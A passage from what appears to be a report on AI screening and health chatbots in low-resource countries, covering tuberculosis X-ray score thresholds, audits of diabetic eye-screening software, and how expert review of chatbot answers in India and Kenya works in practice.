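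*Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) examined records from a clinic for such patients in Maputo, Mozambique. Of 487 new patients in a year, 238 had an X-ray with a qXR score, and clinicians diagnosed 116 of those with tuberculosis. Mozambique's tuberculosis programme had adopted the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 until it could calibrate the threshold locally. Only 58 of the 116 scored at or above 0.5, a sensitivity of 50%.

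Clinicians found the other 58 without the score, by examining patients, ordering laboratory tests and looking at the X-rays themselves. The clinic's records do not show which of these led to each diagnosis. If the clinic had tested or treated only patients with a score of at least 0.5, it could have missed all 58.

Laboratory tests had confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses, so some patients may not have had tuberculosis. Clinicians had also seen the X-rays, which could have made their diagnoses agree with the software more often. However, only 13 of the 24 confirmed cases reached the threshold, a sensitivity of 54%. Doubtful diagnoses therefore do not seem to explain the poor result, although 24 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

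Ruano Camps and colleagues suggest studying a lower threshold for these patients, but the benefit would be limited. Of the 58 patients who scored below 0.5, the software had classed 43 as normal, typically with scores under 0.1. A threshold low enough to flag all of the other 15 would still have caught only 73 of the 116, or 63%.

A better safeguard is to keep a low CAD score from ruling out further tests. Chen and colleagues report that WHO recommends testing both a respiratory sample and urine when a person with HIV has symptoms, is seriously ill or has advanced disease. They argue that CAD should never decide who gets these tests. A high score was still informative in Maputo, where clinicians diagnosed tuberculosis in 58 of the 68 patients with high scores.

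The software produced no score for 249 new patients. The reasons included power cuts, failures to transfer images to the software and the absence of a trained technician. Clinicians diagnosed tuberculosis in 34 of these patients.

### How a team in Manila chose its threshold

WHO's research programme on tropical diseases has published a method for calibrating CAD locally, but it requires a full research study. Min and colleagues write that many users do not know they can change the threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes, step by step, a simpler method that MSF developed in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. The MSF team used CAD4TB, which gives scores from 0 to 100.

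The team used its radiologists' past decisions to set the software's threshold. Before CAD was introduced, the radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have led to the same number of tests. The team chose 25 to miss fewer cases at the start. Matching the radiologists' numbers made the change easier for staff to accept, but it did not show that the software would pick the same people or that its choices would be correct.

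The laboratory's capacity limited how low the software's threshold could be set. The screening site saw up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could test about 30 people referred by the software, or roughly 35% of those screened. More referrals would have delayed the results, and staff might not have been able to find some people again because many residents of Tondo move often for work. The team also raised the laboratory's capacity by buying two more testing machines and hiring technicians, which other programmes could also do if they can afford it.

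In the first two weeks, the software referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%). Based on this small sample, the team quickly raised the threshold to 28, at which the software would have referred 29 of the 88.

After nearly eight months, the team had enough results to see what each range of scores was contributing. Among people with scores from 28 to 31, only 7 of 473 samples were positive (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 (3.5%) for scores from 32 to 35. It raised the threshold to 32. Carnimeo and colleagues calculate the effect of different choices on the people already tested, among whom there were 340 cases:

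| Threshold raised from 28 to | Tests saved | Cases missed | Tests saved per case missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 402 | 7 (2%) | 57 |
| 40 | 963 | 26 (8%) | 37 |
| 60 (manufacturer's recommendation) | 1,579 | 88 (26%) | 18 |

The manufacturer's threshold would have missed about a quarter of these cases. Carnimeo and colleagues report 15.5% in their discussion section, but that figure covers only the additional cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60.

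These percentages exclude people with tuberculosis who scored below 28, because the team tested few of them, so the true share missed is higher at every threshold. After the change to 32, the share of people screened who had confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, a larger drop than missing 2% of cases would produce. Chance or a different mix of people could explain the rest.

The programme had other ways to find tuberculosis in people with low scores. Anyone with symptoms such as a cough of two weeks or more gave sputum regardless of the score, and a radiologist could refer someone the software had not flagged. One staff member felt lucky to have a radiologist who could "disagree, override it". However, Min and colleagues report that more than 60% of the confirmed cases in Tondo had no symptoms, so the symptom rule would not have caught most of them if their scores had been low.

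Staff at first resisted raising the threshold because they did not want to miss patients. Carnimeo and colleagues found that staff became more willing after seeing how few patients with the lowest scores tested positive. Those results let them check the software's performance, which they could not do by looking at one X-ray at a time. Some still worried about patients whose X-rays looked abnormal to them despite a low score. One staff member rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100.

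Choosing a threshold means deciding which patients to miss, and the people affected had little part in that decision. The interviews for the threshold study covered health workers, managers and officials. Carnimeo reports in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* that community participants in Tondo had mixed views on how far to trust the technology.

### When nobody recalibrates

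A software update can make a well-chosen threshold unsuitable. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of INSIGHT CXR on the same task, in which the median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one. If a programme had kept its old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%, and the programme would have sent 769 of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis for a sputum test instead of 542. With a recalibrated threshold, the new version was about as accurate as the old one.

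A laboratory would soon notice that many extra samples. An update that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the programme would send fewer people for tests and miss more cases. Managers might see the fall in referrals as good news.

Sensitivity at a given threshold also varies between products. In a South African evaluation of 12 products, also cited by Chen and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 gave sensitivities ranging from under 50% to 89.1%. The type of image matters too. Many clinics still print X-rays on film, which staff can photograph with a phone. When Codlin and colleagues gave Genki such photographs, people without tuberculosis tended to get higher scores than they did from the original digital files. Finding 91.4% of cases required a threshold of 0.23 for photographs and 0.20 for digital files. At those thresholds, specificity was 81.1% for photographs and 89.3% for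 digital files.

A threshold that works in one population can also fail in another, even with the same software. Old tuberculosis leaves scars that resemble active disease. In the South African evaluation, qXR's specificity at a threshold of 0.5 was 87.3% among people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% among those who had. In a study of hospital patients in Lima, many of whom had other lung diseases, qXR found about 91% of cases but had a specificity of only 32% to 44%. A threshold suited to screening at a market in Kampala could therefore produce more false positives in a hospital than its laboratory can test.

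Chen and colleagues recommend that programmes lock the software version, run any update alongside the old version before switching, and keep the option of returning to the old one. Comparing two versions on stored X-rays is cheap and needs no new patients. It shows whether the scores have changed, but not how many tuberculosis cases the programme misses.

To learn how many tuberculosis cases the software misses, a programme has to test some people who score below the threshold. If 0.1% of them have tuberculosis, the programme would need to test about 3,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one case. Having a specialist re-read a sample of X-rays would cost less but would not find disease that is not visible on an X-ray. A more practical option is to lower the threshold for a few weeks, as the Ugandan team did for longer, and count the cases found just below the usual threshold.

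### Abnormalities other than tuberculosis

A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may also notice a tumour, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A tuberculosis score does not indicate any of these. Some CAD products are also claimed to detect other abnormalities, but Min and colleagues write that there is little evidence for this.

Chest X-rays often show abnormalities other than tuberculosis. At the health centre that houses the Maputo clinic, the software classed 471 of 2,425 readable X-rays (19%) as abnormal but not suggestive of tuberculosis. In Viet Nam, the ten clinicians recorded some other abnormality in about 18% of people without tuberculosis. Many of these may be harmless, and following up every one could require more doctors than a programme saves by using CAD.

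People with a high score and a negative sputum test are a more pressing problem. In the example of 10,000 people in Uganda, a threshold of 0.5 would produce about 470 of them. Some have old scars, some have another disease that needs treatment, and others have tuberculosis that the test missed. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, in which a single routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 cases. More than 30% of those with a high score and a negative first test later turned out to have the disease. The software had flagged these people correctly, and a programme that stopped at the negative test would have missed them.

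In its draft specification, WHO asks manufacturers to study how their software alerts users to additional abnormal findings and poor images. WHO notes that the user will not be a trained radiologist, so an alert helps only if the programme has somewhere to send the patient. The studies in Uganda, Manila and Maputo do not report what happened to people who had an abnormal X-ray but no diagnosis of tuberculosis.

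## Diabetic eye screening in Thailand, India and Rwanda

Diabetic eye screening has no second test as cheap as the sputum test that a tuberculosis programme can use after a high software score. A patient whom the software flags has to see an eye specialist, who may work several hours away. A programme therefore has to decide whether a specialist should look at the photograph before the patient travels, afterwards, or only in an occasional audit.

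Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It often has no symptoms until it is advanced. Without treatment, about half of eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow, go blind within five years, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Laser treatment and injections greatly reduce that risk.

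A nurse or technician photographs each retina. Software grades the retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and checks for signs of macular oedema, which is swelling in the part of the retina used for detailed vision. Severe retinopathy, proliferative retinopathy and macular oedema count as sight-threatening. Programmes usually refer anyone with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with macular oedema. Most also refer patients whose photographs are too dark or blurred to grade. Patients who are not referred go home until the next screening.

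Low-income countries have about 3.7 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with 76.2 in high-income countries (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*).

### A second reading in Thailand

Thailand has a national screening programme in which health workers other than doctors take the photographs. It aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes, but a 2017 report cited in *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* put its coverage at around 50%.

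Google's early attempts to introduce AI screening in Thailand ran into practical problems. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A human-centered evaluation of a deep learning system*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics there. The software rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, including some that nurses thought they could read themselves. Because of slow internet connections, some images took more than a minute to upload while patients queued. Under the study's rules, patients whose photographs were rejected could have to travel to a distant hospital, so nurses at two clinics discouraged patients from taking part.

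Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later tested Google's software in a larger prospective study, published in 2022. The software graded photographs of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and produced a referral decision before each patient left. Retina specialists then read the same photographs as a safety check, known as over-reading. Onyeze, Sartawi and Nayyer (2025) report in *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* that the software detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy, 91.4% sensitivity (confidence interval 87.1 to 95.0) and 95.4% specificity (94.1 to 96.7).

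The specialists who checked the software's results did no better than the software. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the specialists had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 95.5%, judged against a separate panel of experts.

Over-reading can still make screening safer, depending on what the over-reader is allowed to change. Out of 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the software alone would refer 91. If the over-reader made the final decision on every patient, the programme would refer only 85. If the over-reader could add referrals but not cancel them, and their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the programme would refer about 99. It would also refer about 9% of people without sight-threatening disease instead of 5%, so more people would travel unnecessarily. In practice, the software and the specialist probably misread many of the same photographs, so the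 gain would be smaller.

Over-reading every photograph also takes a lot of specialists' scarce time. At two minutes per patient, 7,651 patients would take a specialist 255 hours, or more than six working weeks. Some programmes send specialists only the photographs that the software flagged or could not grade. In one health system that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, this approach had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. It removes many false alarms but does not catch cases that the software misses.

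### Auditing 600,000 screenings in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a network in southern India, has used Google's ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment) software on more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. Google developed the software with its sister company Verily.

How much human review a patient gets depends on where they are screened. At Aravind's hospitals, an ophthalmologist examines every patient. At its small local vision centres, a technician examines the eyes and an ophthalmologist reviews the case remotely. At diabetes clinics, patients get only a photograph and the software's grade. If the software clears a patient there by mistake, nobody is likely to notice until the next screening.

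Brant and colleagues audited the software's performance from January 2019 to July 2023. About once a quarter, they drew a random sample of roughly 400 images from all of the software's users, of which Aravind was the largest. Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 in the United States, graded each image. The published results cover 4,537 Aravind patients at 45 sites, with one image each:

| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Any sight-threatening disease |
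|---|---|---|
| Cases, according to the ophthalmologists | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Cases the software would not have referred | 0% | 3.7% |

The software graded four of the 146 severe cases as only moderate, but it still referred all 146 because moderate retinopathy also leads to a referral. Brant and colleagues therefore report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. The positive predictive value was low partly because they had set the software to favour sensitivity, as a tuberculosis programme might do by choosing a low threshold.

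The 0% applies only to severe and proliferative retinopathy. The software would have sent home 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease, whom the ophthalmologists had classed as having macular oedema. If the sample is representative, that is about 2,200 of the 600,000 patients, although an ophthalmologist would have seen many of them anyway at a hospital or vision centre.

The true figures could be worse for two reasons. Brant and colleagues excluded images on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, which were probably harder than average, and software tends to make more mistakes on hard images. The ophthalmologists also saw only the photograph, so they could not detect disease at the edge of the retina, outside the camera's view, and had to infer macular oedema from fatty deposits instead of measuring the swelling with a scan.

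The paper's authors also include employees of Google and Verily, which make the software, and Aravind, which uses it. The random sampling and outside graders limit how much their interests could have influenced the results, but the authors themselves decided which images to exclude.

Still, few companies publish anything comparable. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large study of how an approved eye-screening AI performs in routine use. They recommend that other companies also monitor their systems after deployment and publish the results, despite the cost.

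### What an audit of this size can detect

Finding no misses among 146 severe cases does not prove that the software never misses one. If the true miss rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

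For 146 cases this gives 2.0%, which can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of cases. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy. If the true miss rate were 2%, the software would have cleared about 450 other patients with disease this severe.

A miss rate of at most 2% is a reassuring average over four and a half years, but a programme also needs to know whether the software is working now. A new camera, a software update or a change in the patients could make it less accurate within days. The 146 severe cases work out at about eight per quarter, and for eight cases the formula gives an upper limit of 31%. If the software were missing 31% of severe cases, a quarterly audit would still have a 5% chance of finding no misses.

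Smaller declines are even easier to overlook:

| True miss rate after a decline | Chance that one quarter's audit finds no miss (8 cases) | Chance that a year's audits find no miss (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 20% | 17% | less than 1% |

Aravind screened about 33,000 people per quarter, of whom roughly 1,200 would have had severe or proliferative retinopathy. At a miss rate of 10%, the software would wrongly clear about 120 of them every quarter. The audit would more likely than not find at least one miss in the first quarter, but there is an 18% chance it would find none in six months. Managers might also take a single miss for bad luck and wait another quarter before acting.

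To rule out a miss rate above 2% every quarter, the auditors would need a sample with about 146 severe cases, so they would have to grade as many images per quarter as they graded in the whole study. They could grade fewer images by sampling only from patients whom the software cleared, since every miss is in that group. If the software missed 10% of severe cases, they would need about 600 of these images to have a 95% chance of finding a missed case, compared with about 930 images drawn from all patients.

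A fall in the share of photographs that the software flags as severe could give an earlier warning than an expert audit. The software grades thousands of photographs a week, so managers could spot a fall quickly without any expert grading. The share was 7.2% in the audit sample, and a drop to 6.5% across a full quarter would be far too large to be chance. Such a drop could have a harmless cause, such as younger patients, but managers could use it to decide when to order a larger expert review. This method would not work if new false alarms replaced the missed cases, and expert audits are still necessary.

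### Photographs that the software or the grader cannot read

Sensitivity and specificity are usually calculated only from photographs good enough to grade. In the Aravind audit, the software rejected 947 of the 4,537 images (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%). Among patients over 60, about a third of images were ungradable, more than twice the share among younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that cataracts and pupils that do not dilate enough may be the cause.

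The programme refers patients whose photographs are ungradable, so it doesn't lose them, but these referrals use up appointments. The software found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674 of the sampled images and could not grade 947. The programme may therefore refer more people to Aravind's specialists because of ungradable photographs than because of visible retinopathy.

Human review could be particularly useful for the images that the software rejected, because the ophthalmologists were able to grade at least 351 of them (37%). If someone in Tamil Nadu read only the rejected photographs, about a fifth of the total, many patients would avoid an unnecessary trip. This would take far less time than reviewing every patient's photographs, and a trained grader who is not a doctor might be able to do it.

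Software can also accept too many photographs. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested an Indian product on 343 patients at a public health centre in Punjab. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts. The software rejected only four eyes, none of them among those 21. A patient with a cataract could therefore get a negative result from a photograph that barely showed the retina.

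The same software found only 26.5% of the eyes with macular oedema and 78.9% of those that needed a referral. Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% for detecting any retinopathy, but this cannot be right, because the software flagged 124 eyes and the graders found retinopathy in 189. They seem to have swapped sensitivity and specificity, since the published counts fit a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 99.6%. The software missed about a third of affected eyes, but a health department that relied on the abstract would think it missed almost none.

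This product was the best of three that the team had tested on 250 other patients. One of the other two flagged 89% of eyes, although graders found retinopathy in only 27%. The company then spent four months retraining the chosen product before the team introduced it.

Better photographs help both software and human graders. In another Punjab study, *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025), about a quarter of the first 80 photographs were ungradable because bright rooms made patients' pupils shrink. After the team covered the windows, painted the walls black and hung thick curtains, 33 of 400 photographs (8.3%) were ungradable. Black paint and curtains cost much less than a specialist's time. Power cuts and voltage surges kept damaging equipment until the team bought a stabiliser and a generator.

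### What waiting for a human costs in Rwanda

Having a person check each result before the patient receives it takes time, and some patients don't come back. Mathenge and colleagues (2022) measured this loss of patients in a randomised trial at four diabetes clinics in Rwanda. They used Cybersight AI, which belongs to the eye-care charity Orbis International, according to Healio's *AI improves diabetic retinopathy followup in underserved regions* (2023).

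The software graded photographs of 827 people and flagged 275 for referral, and the researchers randomised only those 275. One group of 136 received a colour-coded report immediately. The other 139 waited three to five days while a human graded their photographs, and then got their referral advice by text message and phone. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) point out in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* that the trial isolated the effect of the delay because the same software had selected both groups.

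Of the patients who got their result immediately, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The odds ratio was 1.62 (confidence interval 1.00 to 2.61), so the true effect could be much larger or close to zero. Patients who got immediate results also attended sooner.

On these figures, delaying results for human review can lose more patients than the software's mistakes would, even if the reviewer is perfect. Suppose 100 people have disease that needs a referral, and a perfect human grader identifies all of them a few days later. About 40 will attend. Software that gives its result immediately needs to identify only 77 of the 100 to do as well, because 51.5% of those 77, also about 40 people, will attend. With the 91% sensitivity measured in Thailand, the software would identify 91 people, and about 47 would attend.

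The break-even point depends heavily on how much the delay reduces attendance. If immediate results raised attendance by only 5 percentage points, the software would have to identify 89 of the 100. The calculation also ignores false alarms. A human grader who cancels unnecessary referrals saves healthy patients a day's wages and a bus fare, and frees appointments for people who need them.

Over-reading after the patient has the result, as in Thailand, avoids most of this conflict. Patients leave with an answer instead of waiting, and the clinic has to phone only the few whose result changes. Some of those patients will be upset to learn that they are not healthy after all, and the clinic won't be able to reach others.

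Holding back the result for a partial review may remove the benefit of speed altogether. Leigh and colleagues report that 35.5% of patients in a US programme attended within 90 days when software alone graded the photographs, compared with 12.0% when humans did. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11.7% attended under a hybrid of the two. The programme used these arrangements at different times and did not randomise patients, so other changes may explain part of the gap.

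The advantage comes from speed. Leigh and colleagues note that a human grader at the clinic or on a live video link could also give results on the spot. Few low-resource clinics have such a grader. In *Feasibility and acceptance of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in Rwanda* (Whitestone, Nkurikiye and colleagues, 2024), the human grader held a British certification.

Staff can also raise attendance without AI. *From Algorithm to Care*, an article on screening for glaucoma, another cause of blindness, cites a randomised trial in New York of navigators, who guide patients through the health system. Attendance at the first eye examination was 51.8% with a navigator and 38.1% without. The gain was slightly larger than in Rwanda, so a programme that uses human grading first might be able to make up for the delay by paying people to follow up with patients.

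### Counselling on the spot in Tanzania

A larger trial in Tanzania found a bigger difference. It randomised 2,378 people at 24 hospitals to standard or AI-supported screening, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). In the standard group, a health worker at a hospital graded the photographs and patients got their results by phone, often weeks later. In the AI group, patients got their results immediately and a health worker counselled them face to face.

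Among people who needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group and 18.2% of the standard group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

The Tanzanian trial has an important advantage over the Rwandan one. According to Ansari and colleagues, it counted attendance among everyone who truly had referable disease, whereas the Rwandan trial included only people whom the software had flagged. Patients whom the software missed should therefore have lowered the AI group's attendance, but that group still had much higher attendance.

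But the trial tested immediate results and personal counselling together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The eight-week limit also favoured the AI group, because a patient in the standard group who heard the result after four weeks had only four weeks left to attend. Some patients in the standard group may have attended after the limit.

Two non-randomised studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed point the same way:

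| Country | Attended after AI screening | Attended after human grading | Time allowed | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% | 12 months | Yes |
| Tanzania | 35.9% | 18.2% | 8 weeks | Yes |
| China | 77.8% | 58.4% | 2 weeks | No |
| Thailand | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Not stated | No |

Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group but do not explain why they differ. The Thai patients in the AI group also got automatic text reminders, and the Chinese patients got treatment advice, so the results cannot be attributed to the software's speed alone. None of these figures measure how many people kept their sight.

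### After the referral

Even with immediate results, nearly half of the referred patients in Rwanda and almost two thirds in Tanzania did not attend. At the health centre in Punjab, Duggal and colleagues referred 64 people and tried to phone them a month later. They reached 28, of whom 9 had gone. That is 14% of everyone referred and 32% of those reached, but the true share is uncertain because the people who did not answer may have behaved differently. Eleven people said they had not gone because of the harvest, which was the most common reason. Five of the nine who went chose facilities that had no eye care.

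Distance also deterred some people from being screened in the first place. When Chauhan and colleagues invited people with diabetes to a local health centre, 40% declined, often because of the journey. When the team offered screening at home with a smartphone camera and AI, 13% declined. The software could grade a photograph quickly and without an internet connection, but patients screened at home still waited up to seven days for a community health worker to bring the report.

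Having a specialist in the same building affects follow-up attendance more than any change in the software. *From Algorithm to Care* cites a glaucoma programme in Odisha, India, that did not use AI. Of the people referred from within its base hospital, 96.0% attended the next examination, compared with 58.2% of those referred from community screening. The hospital patients had already travelled there, and may have been more worried about their eyes.

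If more patients did attend, many health systems could not see them all. Suppose a region of one million people has 40,000 people with diabetes and 3.7 ophthalmologists, the average for low-income countries. In the Aravind sample, about 36% of images were ungradable or showed moderate or worse retinopathy. If annual screening referred 36% of the region's patients with diabetes, there would be 14,400 referrals a year. Each ophthalmologist would have to see about 16 of these patients every working day, in addition to cataract surgery and other work.

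Having graders read the rejected photographs before anyone is referred could avoid up to 3,100 of those appointments, if 37% of the photographs were readable and showed no disease. In a region like this, that might be a better use of a reviewer's time than checking photographs the software has already graded. Patients with rejected photographs would have to wait for their results, and some would not come back, but the other four fifths of patients could still get their results before leaving the clinic.

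## Health chatbots whose answers are checked by experts

People who run health chatbots, which answer questions in a messaging app, have to decide whether an expert should check each answer before the user sees it. Checking first makes the user wait, but checking afterwards means the user may act on a mistake before anyone corrects it. Eye-screening programmes face a similar choice, because patients may not return for a result that is held back until a specialist has read the photograph.

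Three services involve experts in different ways. CataractBot, for eye-surgery patients in India, sends every answer immediately and asks hospital staff to check it afterwards. ASHABot, for India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), forwards only the questions the AI cannot answer. PROMPTS, for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, forwards urgent and complicated questions.

### CataractBot: an answer now and a check later

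Microsoft Research and Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore built CataractBot for people having cataract surgery and the relatives who look after them. Users ask questions on WhatsApp in English or one of four Indian languages. GPT-4 looks for an answer in documents chosen by the hospital's staff and replies within about ten seconds (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, *CataractBot*, 2024). A question mark on the reply shows that nobody has checked it. If the documents contain no answer, the reply is "I don't know".

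The software also sends the question and the reply to the patient's surgeon, or to a patient coordinator for questions about things like insurance or appointment times. If the reviewer approves the reply, its question mark becomes a green tick. If the reviewer rejects it, the mark becomes a red cross, and the software tells the patient to wait for a correction. The reviewer then types a few words, GPT-4 uses them to write a new reply, and the patient receives it with a green tick. If the reviewer has not responded within three hours, the software alerts a second reviewer.

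Every evening, a senior surgeon reviewed CataractBot's corrected answers, chose those that applied to patients in general and edited them where necessary. The software added them to the knowledge base overnight. The surgeon once approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the chatbot gave it to three people before someone fixed it.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) followed a pilot with 49 users and analysed 24 weeks of chatbot use by 318 patients and relatives, who sent 1,992 messages. Of 1,797 replies, the reviewers (five doctors and two coordinators) approved 1,347 (75%), rejected 319 (18%) and did not respond to 131 (7%). Almost half of the rejected replies were "I don't know", so the reviewers were often supplying a missing answer rather than correcting a mistake. Only about 8% of the corrections to medical replies changed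 a fact, or roughly 1% of all the medical replies they checked.

The share of replies that reviewers marked accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. The growing knowledge base probably explains much of this rise, but automation bias may also have made the reviewers less careful. One doctor in the pilot said the answers had improved and added, "I am mostly just saying yes." Sachdeva and colleagues do not report having other doctors grade the approved replies a second time.

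Doctors also disagreed with each other. One approved advice to wait 10 days after surgery before washing the hair, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the knowledge base, so later patients could get either.

### Twenty seconds of work and a wait of nearly three hours

The pilot's second-line doctor estimated that checking an answer took 15 to 20 seconds. At that speed, checking all 1,797 replies would take 7.5 to 10 hours, shared among seven people over 24 weeks, plus the time to write corrections. But the average check came after 160 minutes, because surgeons were operating or seeing patients and looked at their phones during breaks. More than half of the medical questions went to the second doctor. One patient's relative in the pilot pointed out that eye drops were due every two hours, so a slower answer was useless.

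Reviewers left about 25% of CataractBot's logistical replies unchecked, compared with 1% of its medical ones. Many logistical questions came the day before surgery, when patients repeatedly asked what time to arrive. The bot had no access to the hospital's schedule, so a coordinator had to answer each patient individually. These answers could not go into the knowledge base, so they did not reduce the coordinators' future work.

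Doctors also passed some simple medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery, to the coordinators. This saved doctors time, but it meant that coordinators rather than doctors checked some medical answers.

### ASHABot: experts for the unanswered questions

A hospital can ask a patient's own surgeon to check each reply, but India has too few doctors to do this for its ASHAs. The nonprofit Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research therefore designed ASHABot to use experts more sparingly. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) tested it in Rajasthan with 20 ASHAs and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training.

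GPT-4 searches a knowledge base of government guidelines and training manuals. If it finds an answer, the ASHA receives it immediately and no nurse-midwife checks it. Otherwise the ASHA sees "I don't know", and the software sends the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three have given relevant answers, GPT-4 summarises the majority view for the ASHA. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add this answer to the knowledge base.

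Over 107 days, the ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, including 1,612 clinical questions. ASHABot answered 84% of the clinical questions alone and forwarded the other 264. The software sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, about 26 per question. They agreed to 1,491 of these requests and sent 788 messages in response. Only 19 of the 264 questions got a consensus answer, which took an average of 58.6 hours. By then, the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

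The nurse-midwives had several reasons for not responding. They were not paid for this work, and some felt overwhelmed by the number of questions or thought them too basic. Other questions were unclear, such as one about a dose that left out whether it was for a mother or a newborn, and the nurse-midwives could not ask for details. Some also ignored questions they could not answer because they feared being judged for not knowing. CataractBot's doctors similarly worried about leaving a written record.

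The rule requiring three answers added to the problem, since questions received only 2.3 answers on average. Accepting a single answer would have helped more ASHAs but protected them less from one nurse-midwife's mistake.

Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports that 869 ASHAs have since joined and that the service has handled more than 24,000 messages. It also claims that nurses' answers reach the ASHA "within hours", which may be true now, but in the field study most forwarded questions never received a consensus answer.

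### PROMPTS: thousands of questions and about a dozen nurses

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, runs PROMPTS, a text-message service that works on basic phones. Women enrol at health facilities, receive advice and appointment reminders, and can text questions for free. According to AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI*, the software sorts messages into more than 30 categories and flags urgent ones. It answers routine questions automatically and sends the others to a helpdesk staffed by people with clinical training.

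PROMPTS began with about 100 questions a day. By February 2025 it was receiving about 12,000 a day and had 3 million registered mothers, according to IDRC, a Canadian research funder. Jacaranda's entry on MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, gives a figure of more than 15,000 questions a day.

Accounts differ on how many answers a person checks before they are sent. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* that the software answered roughly 86% of questions automatically. The Rockefeller Foundation puts the figure at about 70%, with the rest going to about a dozen nurses. But Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, describes staff reviewing every suggested reply before it goes out, with about 5,000 questions coming in a day. These accounts may describe different periods. A dozen people could hardly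 review everything now, since each would have to read 1,000 replies a day.

Reported response times also vary. Vatsa and colleagues write that agents are on duty day and night and respond to high-priority cases within a minute. Jacaranda Health's *Helpdesk Stories*, written when the service received up to 3,000 questions a day, gives a target of one hour. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* describes agents handling urgent cases by day and automation helping mothers at night, so a woman who reports bleeding at 2 a.m. may get an automated response first.

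Jacaranda trains its AI on past conversations with mothers, so the nurses' replies may influence later answers. Its director, Sathy Rajasekharan, describes the automated replies as "validated" in Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI*. But the public accounts do not describe a doctor approving each correction, as a senior surgeon does for CataractBot.

Vatsa and colleagues tested PROMPTS in a randomised trial with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities in 2021 and 2022. Women at facilities that offered PROMPTS did slightly better on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of their own care after birth. The gains were 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

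The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, the outcome that the helpdesk's handling of urgent messages should affect most. The confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations, so a small benefit is possible. The trial tested the whole service, including the reminders, and did not measure whether the helpdesk's answers were correct. Jacaranda has also changed the AI since the trial.

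### How quickly a queue grows

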